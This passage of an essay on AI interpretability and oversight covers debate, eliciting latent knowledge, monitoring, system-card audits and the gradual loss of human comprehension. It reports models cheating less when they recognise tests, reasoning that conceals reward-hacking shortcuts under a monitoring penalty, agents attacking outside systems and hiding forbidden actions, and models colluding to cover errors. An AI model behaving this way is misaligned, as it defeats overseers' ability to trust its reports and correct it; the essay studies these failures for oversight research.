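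*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrate more accurate models, because they mark right answers as wrong. Training each model in a chain to satisfy the one below could therefore pass an error all the way up, and penalize the first model that corrected it.

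These mistakes are all unintentional. If several models in the chain shared a hidden aim, they might deliberately cover for one another, and then their error rates in ordinary tests would be almost no help in judging how reliable the chain is.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

People can measure a link's reliability only on questions they can answer, and an AI interpreter that gets all of those right may still be wrong about the rest. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond.

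The diamond is in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so it still shows a diamond. The predictor must represent the theft somehow, since it correctly forecasts what the camera will show. So the developers train a *reporter* to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases, where people know the answer.

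Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and states it in terms humans understand. For instance, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, and the translator would search those points for the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

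In every case that people can judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. They differ only when a person would be fooled, in which case the translator would answer that the diamond is gone and the simulator would answer that it is safe. If the people labelling the training cases make a mistake, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it makes the same mistake.

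An AI interpreter is a reporter of this kind. Researchers could try to catch a simulator by staging thefts that fool the camera but not the researchers, much as they train hidden aims into models to test interpreters. This would rule out a reporter that simulates someone who sees only the video, but not one that simulates the researchers, who know about the staged thefts and could still be fooled by a better one. Examining the reporter's internals might show whether it is a simulator, but if the reporter is complicated, people would need an interpreter they already trust to examine it.

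Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the translator or the simulator, and that this is enough reason to worry. Translation might well be simpler to learn, since the predictor has already worked out what happened. But in a chain of models the question comes up again at every link, because each new interpreter could be simulating the model that checks it.

### Debate

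One way to reduce the problem is to help people judge more questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge may know much less than either debater, but a debater that lies faces an opponent capable enough to notice.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which depends on how a library behaves. The AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up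 which version the company runs without reading the rest of the code.

Debate saves the judge a lot of work because it follows only one path through an argument. If every claim rests on ten smaller claims and this continues for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom, but the judge has to check only one. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman described the hope that every answer people rely on would rest on something a human fully understood. If that worked, people wouldn't have to trust the interpreter.

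Experiments have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical subjects. Human judges chose between two statements, and about half of the judges started out with a false belief about the subject. Questioning a single AI adviser didn't help, but reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only a little above the 50% they would get by guessing.

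AI judges, which would have to do most of the judging in a long chain, benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. A critic helped the judge in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Models may help a weak judge more by trying to resolve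 their disagreement together than by arguing to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak judges did better with the collaborative format in 10 of 12 conditions.

### Obfuscated arguments

The most serious objection to debate came from Barnes and Christiano, who were trying to make it work. *Debate update* reports that in their debates between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate.

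Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know isn't prime, though nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has none picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, but they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied. The dishonest debater keeps adding plausible subclaims that each have about a 50% chance of being true. After enough of these, the argument almost certainly contains an error, but neither debater knows where it is.

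Checking steps at random doesn't help much when very few are wrong. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, checking 100 of them will find it 1% of the time. Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile, so the judge can't reject everything complicated. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish an argument if it is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if many steps are wrong. If 5% of the steps are wrong, checking 100 at random will find an error more than 99% of the time.

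This is especially a problem for explaining superhuman models. An expert often knows an answer through concepts that a layperson lacks. Breaking the reasoning into steps a layperson can check may make it so long that even the expert couldn't find a mistake in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the similar point that a computation can be short for an AI while the version people can judge is too long to write out. Barnes and Christiano think iterated amplification has the same limitation.

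Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with this. It works as follows:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach something a person can judge.

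Bob no longer has to find the error. In the RSA-2048 case, he could give each of the two claims a 50% probability, and Alice couldn't show that either number was too low without knowing where the factors are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computation than she uses.

However, Alice can lose even when she is right. Suppose her correct argument has 10,000 steps, all of which must hold. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the whole argument has a probability of less than 0.01%, and Alice may be unable to show that any one of his numbers is unreasonable. The proof that an honest Alice can win therefore requires her argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion only slightly. An earlier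 version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

This is an advance, because an obfuscated argument now loses instead of confusing the judge. But it leaves open whether the claims people most need to check have stable arguments. There might be a stable argument that a model rarely gives dangerous advice, since that claim could survive a few mistakes in the analysis, but there probably isn't one that the model has no hidden trigger, because a single mistake could conceal the trigger.

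### Whether checking is easier than producing

A sceptic could say that the chain only shifts the need for trust, because people who don't trust the interpreter have to trust the model that vouches for it, and then the model that vouches for that one. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this objection. If each judge in a stack sees only what the previous judge passed on, later judges have no information that earlier ones lacked, so adding judges can't reveal a fabrication that the first judge had no way to detect.

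The proof doesn't apply to judges who can gather their own evidence rather than just pass on a verdict. An AI that checks an interpreter could inspect the target model, run its own experiments and see whether the interpreter's predictions come true.

The standard reply to the sceptic is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Factoring a 617-digit number is extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors to check them. If explanations of AI models are like this, a weak model could check the work of a much stronger one. The guards' advantage in the formula for nested oversight expresses the same idea, and without that advantage a chain of overseers is no better than a single step.

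The reply clearly holds for formal proofs, and it can hold where a checker can ask random questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is one half, and each check uses fresh random choices, a false claim passes 20 checks less than once in a million tries. The checks are independent because the checker makes its own random choices, so it doesn't matter whether the models share a blind spot. But each check needs a good chance of exposing a false claim, so looking at random rows wouldn't work for the parity table, where only one row is wrong.

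The reply fails where judging an answer takes as much skill as finding it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves couldn't tell just by looking that a strange bishop retreat was good. Even on problems with checkable answers, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better at checking than the judge was. How much better the critic was at checking than at solving didn't predict whether it helped.

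*Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that a chain of judges has to end in something that needs no further judge, such as a proof checker, a definition or an agreed standard. No single endpoint works for every question, because Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out a general method for deciding what programs do. So it makes sense to ask where the chain would end for each kind of claim an interpreter might make.

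If an interpreter claims that a certain feature makes a model refuse requests, the chain can end in an experiment in which people switch the feature off and see whether the model stops refusing. If it claims to have found an input that makes the model write dangerous code, people can try the input. Critics also helped most with checkable claims like these in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, because the critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which the program failed.

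A weaker model could confirm a warning by checking the one case the interpreter points to. But if the interpreter reports that the model has no hidden aim, no single experiment could confirm that, because the weaker model would have to rule out every place where the interpreter might have missed something.

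## What each view implies for verifying that a model is aligned

Before releasing a superhuman model, a developer has to judge whether it is aligned, meaning it will do what people intend even when nobody is checking. The claims the developer could justify depend on which of the four views is right.

### Four claims a developer could make

| View | Claim before release | Evidence | Who could check it | What it would miss |
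|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI interpreters can explain the model | "We know why it behaves as it does" | People who read the explanations can predict what it does in new cases | Specialists with access to its internals | Dangers nobody asked about |
| Explanations must lose information | "We looked for these problems and fixed the ones we found" | Experiments confirming each problem and each fix | Anyone able to repeat the experiments | Whatever the explanations left out |
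| A track record is enough | "It fails less than once in so many uses" | Tests and records of real use | Anyone who can run the model | Very rare failures, and good behaviour put on for tests |
| Algorithms can verify the model | "The chance of a defined catastrophe is below this number" | An estimate calculated from its weights | Anyone with the weights and the training records | Harms the definition overlooks |

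No developer could honestly make the first claim today. In CHIVE, interpretability tools didn't help AI predictors work out how a changed prompt would change a model's behaviour. Nobody can make the fourth claim either, because ARC has no estimator that works on large trained networks. Developers can already make the second claim, but it doesn't establish how much they missed. If the sceptics are right, developers should also limit what the model can do, so that a missed problem causes less damage.

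The third claim is the easiest for outsiders to test, and a test from November 2026 shows how it can fail. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if the drop is typical, a developer whose tests were recognizable as tests would underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

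### Amodei's brain scan

The best-known plan for seeing past such behaviour comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wants something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. He argues that judging a model by its answers is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but isn't reliable.

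Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within 5–10 years (between 2030 and 2035) it would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these dates, the most capable models could easily arrive years before there is a reliable way to diagnose them.

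The 2027 goal now looks far from being met. In Anthropic's auditing game, the agent with a natural language autoencoder still missed the hidden motive at least 85% of the time. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks fully to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that people need tools now to investigate why models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public roadmap of high-priority safety goals contains no goal for alignment.

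### Nanda's case for combining methods

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability probably won't reliably detect deception in a superintelligent model. He used to believe it was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

Nanda's most important reason is that it is very hard to prove that a model isn't deceptive. Even if researchers understood 99% of a model, they wouldn't know whether there was deception in the other 1%. Current tools make errors, and researchers have no known correct answers to check them against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner mechanisms, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to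 arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

Nanda thinks critics of behavioural tests often don't hold interpretability to the same standard. He would combine the two. Probes take very little compute, so developers could run them on everything a model does and use a more compute-intensive check, such as an AI that reads the model's reasoning, whenever a probe flags something. They could also edit a model's reasoning so that it concludes it isn't in a test, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

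Combining methods helps a lot if they miss different things. Five independent checks that each miss 20% of deceptive models would together catch about 99.97%, which is better than Nanda's 99.9%. But a deceptive model that knew about all five would try to evade them all, so the misses probably wouldn't be independent. Nanda doesn't expect a combination to reach 99.9% for superintelligence either. His case for combining methods is mainly about the less capable but still dangerous models that will come first.

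He is also less confident than his conclusion sounds. The optimists are counting on huge numbers of AI researchers working on interpretability before superintelligence arrives. He thinks this may well happen, and says he can't predict what the result would be.

### The pragmatic turn and its critics

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later made a similar change to its own research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest methods first and measures success on a concrete task, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

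The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, but came to think it learned little from these scores. For example, it had expected detectors built from their features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary probes, and they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were still useful for finding things nobody was looking for.

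The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers built a *steering vector*, a list of numbers representing the model's awareness of being tested, by comparing its activations on just two prompts. When they subtracted this vector from the activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

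This is a good argument for pragmatism, because the researchers understood very little of the model and still exposed a serious flaw in its evaluation. But the 8% is hard to interpret, because subtracting a vector might itself cause bad behaviour, and the team calls ruling this out a core difficulty. Subtracting the vector also removed only part of the awareness, so the true rate could be higher.

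Lucius Bushnaq had already defended full understanding in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (Segerie and Bushnaq, 2023), a public debate published before the DeepMind team changed course. He agreed that most interpretability research was bad, but thought researchers were looking at the wrong units. Someone who recorded every transistor in a laptop and looked for "the Safari transistor" would get nowhere, even though the laptop runs programs that people can understand one at a time. Bushnaq expects that a network's activations can similarly be translated into a simpler algorithm that does exactly the same thing. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, he takes a network's ability to generalise as a sign that a shorter description exists.

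By Bushnaq's strict test, you understand a language model when you can write a program yourself, without training a network, that does a decent job of the same task. Passing this test would also solve much of Nanda's problem of proving a negative, because a developer could run the rewritten program and leave out whatever nobody understood.

Segerie objected that researchers had needed a large circuit to explain how a small model chooses between "John" and "Mary" at the end of a sentence, and even that circuit didn't account for all of the model's performance. He thought writing a program from scratch would be easier than extracting one from a network. Bushnaq replied that the circuit was so messy because researchers had assumed it was made of particular components of the network.

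The evidence since then is mixed. ARC still can't fully explain a trained network with 432 weights, which supports Segerie's view. But Cammarata's finding that most neurons have one main function suggests that researchers may have given up too early, although it also suggests that Bushnaq was wrong about neurons. The DeepMind team doesn't rule out full understanding and describes it as one bet among several. The two companies' changes of direction are therefore only weak evidence that full understanding is impossible, but better evidence that people who build these models don't expect it soon enough to rely on it.

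### Training a model to look good

Any of these methods can stop working if developers train a model on the results. Suppose a model earns rewards by taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem, and developers penalise it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Training will tend to favour the second option because the model still gets the reward.

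*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, language about shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

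Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, silent shortcuts became about four times as common, and openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The comparison is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it covers only two runs.

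Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody penalises it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more tempting to rely on explanations of activations instead.

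Google's run didn't test whether those explanations would degrade in the same way. There is reason to expect them to degrade less, because a model presumably can't plan a shortcut without representing it somewhere in its activations, even if it never writes about it. However, the model could avoid a penalty by changing the representation just enough that the interpreter describes it as something else. This should be fairly easy if the interpreter stays fixed while the model trains against it. Retraining the interpreter would help, but a natural language autoencoder could still leave the shortcut out of its explanation and lose very little reward.

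Developers can create the same pressure without including the interpreter in training. Amodei compares his brain scan for models to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see whether it is working. But a model, unlike a tumour, might learn to avoid detection. Suppose an audit flags 100 models and developers retrain each one until it passes. If retraining fixes the aims of 60 models and only changes how the other 40 represent theirs, all 100 will pass and the audit results won't distinguish the two groups.

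The obvious precaution is to keep one interpreter out of development and use it only for the final check, as teachers keep exam questions secret until the exam. This works best the first time, because if the model fails and developers keep changing it until it passes, they are training against the final check too.

### What system cards report

AI companies publish their test results in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's now regularly include interpretability work. For the Claude Mythos Preview card in April 2026, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic reports that natural language autoencoders also suggested that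 Mythos Preview suspected more often than it said that it was being tested.

For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic chose features for worrying concepts such as deception, searched for training transcripts in which those features were unusually active, and had people review those transcripts. This is a sensible way to search millions of transcripts, but it can only find the kinds of trouble that somebody thought to list.

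The Mythos 5.2 card from November 2026 includes scores for such evidence. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal evidence links a given state to the model's behavior. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher for awareness of being tested, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the transcripts that scored 6 or higher, the judge thought the awareness had shaped a substantive choice.

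cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of *how* the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This matters a great deal for anyone using the audit. Suppose the audit had found misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and the model had behaved well in the 43% only because it recognised a test. If it would otherwise have misbehaved there as often as in the rest, the true rate would be about 1.8%, which isn't a dramatic difference. But the model may recognise tests most easily in exactly the scenarios where it would do the most harm. And if the audit had found no misbehaviour at all, as with Sonnet 4.5, there would be nothing to scale up.

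Outside readers can't check the 43% because they would need the transcripts and the model's activations. They can test the method on open models, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released autoencoders and training code, but good results there wouldn't show that the method worked on Mythos. Anyone with access to the public version can test its behaviour, as peralice did, but the public has to take on trust the internal evidence that is supposed to show whether good behaviour is misleading.

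Developers don't yet base their case that a model is aligned on understanding how it works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of the models' actual training, and an alignment assessment. It argues separately that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This approach is closest to the track-record view, with interpretability as one extra source of evidence.

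The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". The company had become less certain after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The company was right to revise the rating, but it was responding to what models had already done, and an interpreter is supposed to reveal such problems beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still low for the newest model. But he complains that such ratings are ultimately "vibes", because the company collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement without a clear rule.

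Letting an independent group see the unpublished evidence can narrow the gap between what Anthropic knows and what the public can check. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users. It has therefore begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. METR could examine the transcripts behind a figure like the 43% and look for evidence that Anthropic had overlooked. But it would still need to run its own experiments to check an interpreter's descriptions of activations.

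## What each view implies for the gradual loss of human comprehension

Even if a developer verifies that a superhuman model is aligned, people could still understand less every year about the world it helps to run. An AI interpreter might be able to explain every decision the model makes, but people would understand those decisions only if they asked for the explanations, and they might never ask. Similarly, most people accept a website's terms of service without reading them, even though a lawyer could explain the terms in an hour.

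### How institutions lose track

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. In its account, organisations hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better, and their competitors then have to do the same. AI soon produces more work than people can understand or supervise.

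Suppose a city's planning department reads every page of its decisions today, and AI doubles the number of pages each year. With the same staff, the department will be able to read half of them next year and about 3% in five years. It could ask another AI to review the rest, but its oversight would then depend on more AI, which is what it is trying to oversee.

Citizens also find it harder to object, because a good objection to a decision requires some idea of how the department reached it and what else it could have done. Kulveit and colleagues worry that laws and the whole economy could become too complicated for people to understand. Someone accused of breaking such a law might need an AI to find out what the law prohibits.

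None of this requires the model to be deceptive or opaque. Even if every page came with an accurate explanation, the department would have no more time to read.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair criticism of predictions that AI will run the whole economy, but people can lose their understanding of AI's work with much less progress. AI already writes faster than people read, so the share of its work that people understand could keep falling even if models stopped improving.

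### Half a million lines in 11 days

Software is a good place to look for a gradual loss of human comprehension, because AI already writes so much of it. In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days while one engineer supervised.

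A careful reader who gets through 300 lines an hour would need about 1,800 hours, or 45 weeks of full-time work, to read the original code. The translation was longer, and the final change added just over a million lines, which would take about 3,400 hours to read. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up would take 260 such readers.

Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on two more copies of Claude, which reviewed each change, and on Bun's tests, which made more than a million checks. The translation introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has fixed. That is about one for every 53,000 added lines, so a reader who spotted every one would find one about every 177 hours of reading.

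Many of the bugs would have been easy to miss, because most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but does different things. For example, code inside a Zig assertion always runs, but the Rust assertion that Claude used removes that code from the released program. It seems reasonable that nobody read every line.

The example also shows that lines per hour is a poor measure of understanding. Sumner says anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust code, because Claude kept its structure. The team's knowledge of the old program therefore carried over to a million lines that nobody had fully read. The team would not have had this advantage with a program an AI had designed from scratch.

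### What developers still know about their code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people understand code they produced with AI. Thirty-five participants solved one small programming task by themselves and another with a chatbot, then looked for errors planted in both programs. On average, they were 20% faster with code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

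These differences are fairly small, but the programs were small too. Each task required only one method, a short block of code that someone can read in minutes. When a program has half a million lines, people can't make up for what they missed by rereading all of it.

Teams may not notice that they understand less of their software. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other accounts, mostly by people who work in software. It defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to do its work. The accounts describe this gap growing while the code works and passes its tests, then showing up when someone has to change or explain the code.

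By then, a team may turn to AI again. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described handing bugs to AI because nobody on the team could understand the code. Investigators of AI systems face the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to solve a coding test. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the outside investigators had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

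*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that developers have always used libraries they didn't fully understand, and that no single developer understands all of a large system. A team can cope with this as long as somebody understands each part. Tavantzis and colleagues say the problem begins when nobody on the team can fill a gap in someone else's knowledge. An AI interpreter could fill it, but the team would then have access to an understanding that none of its members had.

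### Horvitz and West's three trends

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published an editorial on the gradual loss of human comprehension in *Science* in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they want people to keep enough insight into AI models for meaningful oversight, which they don't think requires understanding every parameter, and they see three trends that make this harder.

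The first is that AI systems increasingly design and improve other AI systems. People can see that the results get better but find it harder to explain why, which Horvitz and West call "operational opacity". This is a harder case than Bun because a new training method has no familiar original to compare it with. People could still follow what Anthropic's automated researchers did in 2026, though Anthropic warned that this might not last.

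AI systems also increasingly communicate with one another, and their language could drift away from the words and reasoning people use. Horvitz and West call the result "interactional opacity". *The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) gives the early example of Moltbook, a social network for AIs where users registered more than 2.5 million agents, some of which stopped using English. Carter admits that Moltbook is much closer to "AI slop" than to science. An interpreter might be able to translate what the agents write, but people would have to ask for the translation and trust it.

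The third trend is that AI learns about people faster than people learn about AI. An assistant that someone uses for years can build a detailed model of that person's preferences, fears and need to belong. An interpreter with such a model could be an excellent tutor, but it could also learn which explanations reassure that person, whether or not they are true.

TechRadar reports the editorial's claim that people's understanding of AI is declining. This seems too strong, since researchers can explain more about neural networks now than when GPT-3 came out. More plausibly, our understanding is growing, but more slowly than the models' complexity.

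Horvitz and West worry that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". Better interpretability wouldn't fix this, because if AI advice is nearly always good, most people will reasonably stop asking for the reasons, just as they don't check why a satnav chose a route.

### Metformin and knowledge that people can use

Carter, a computational biologist, is concerned with what AI discovers rather than how it works. A discovery has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators before it helps anyone, so the people who work there have to be able to understand it. If AI scientists develop concepts that don't match ours, they could produce a mass of findings that no institution can interpret or use.

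Carter cites metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. Carter stresses that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to animal studies and clinical trials, and that AI discoveries may not have such a history.

But metformin seems to be a better example for the other side. Drug trials don't depend on knowing the mechanism, so they would work just as well if an AI had suggested the drug for reasons no one could follow. A regulator needs practical knowledge, such as the right dose and the side effects, which is much less than understanding how the drug works.

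Carter could answer that people still have to choose which ideas to test. If AI proposes a million drugs and hospitals can run only a thousand trials, people who can't judge the proposals will have to rely on the AI's ranking. If an AI's theory is about a property of cells that people can't name or detect, researchers would have to learn a new concept before they could test it. A working result is also less useful if nobody can reuse the idea behind it, which is Krenn's worry about AI-designed physics experiments.

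Most government decisions are also much harder to test than a pill. For example, a country can't give a new constitution to half its citizens and compare them with the other half.

### What the views predict

If the optimists are right about AI interpreters, people will be able to understand almost anything on demand but will seldom do so. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes physicists who already use AI this way. Suvrat Raju and a colleague tested models on 50 unpublished research problems. When they showed GPT-6 Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently got wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in them. It had answered 49 of the 50 correctly. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the wrong solutions, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day.

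These physicists could follow the corrections once they saw them. But Raju doesn't plan a second version of the test, because physicists have nearly run out of well-defined calculations that are hard enough. Experts may therefore become unable to test a model properly while they can still learn from it.

Understanding on demand might not last either. A person needs some background to follow an explanation, and people who never do the work may never acquire it. An explanation that satisfied an engineer in 2026 could be useless to a successor who had always left such problems to AI. Fewer people could then understand an explanation of the model, even though the model would be no harder to explain.

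The sceptics predict a loss that more time and better teaching couldn't reverse. People might like the explanations they got, but these would leave out the ideas that mattered. Conitzer's ants would be in this position if their humans could tell them where the food was but not about the anteater farm. People who hear a simplified explanation may also feel that they understand, so this loss could be harder to notice than a loss caused by neglect.

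People who favour track records or verification algorithms expect humans to keep checking things they don't understand. Since the Lean proof of November 2026, for example, mathematicians have known that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but few if any can explain the hardest part of the proof. A society could handle many questions this way, confirming that its bridges stand, its medicines work and its models have a low estimated chance of causing a catastrophe.

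However, people can only check what they know to ask about. People who don't understand how an AI-run economy works can check whether unemployment is below 5%, but they may not know that another arrangement would suit them better. ARC's method has the same limitation, because somebody still has to define the catastrophe. So even perfect verification would protect people only against harms they can describe. It wouldn't preserve their ability to object, which Kulveit and colleagues worry they will lose.

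### Signs that would tell them apart

The error-finding test that Oertel and colleagues used could help distinguish these outcomes. Suppose a government plants 100 errors in copies of AI-written rules for paying benefits. One group of officials looks for the errors without AI. Another group studies the rules with an AI interpreter for a week, then looks for the errors without it. AI checkers also look for the errors, with no human help.

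If the first group finds 20 errors and the second finds 80, the rules are explainable but the officials don't normally understand them. If the second group also finds only 20, and a month of study doesn't help, the sceptics' view looks more likely. The AI checkers' score would then measure how well verification works without human understanding. Repeating the test every year with newer models would show whether people were falling further behind.

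The test's one serious weakness is that people can plant only errors they can think of. Officials might find all of these and still miss a problem that involves a concept they lack. Comparing the planted errors with real ones discovered later would help.

There are cheaper signs too:

- How often people ask for an explanation. If good explanations exist and almost nobody opens them, understanding is going unused.
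- How often officials overrule an AI, and how often they turn out to be right. A low rate by itself could mean that the AI is usually right or that the officials have given up.
- How long it takes to fix a failure when the AI is unavailable.
- How complicated new laws are, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking.

Some of the practitioners whom Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed use reliability measures to detect cognitive debt. These measures could give a late warning at best, since the practitioners themselves say the debt builds up while the software is working well.

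### What it costs to keep people informed

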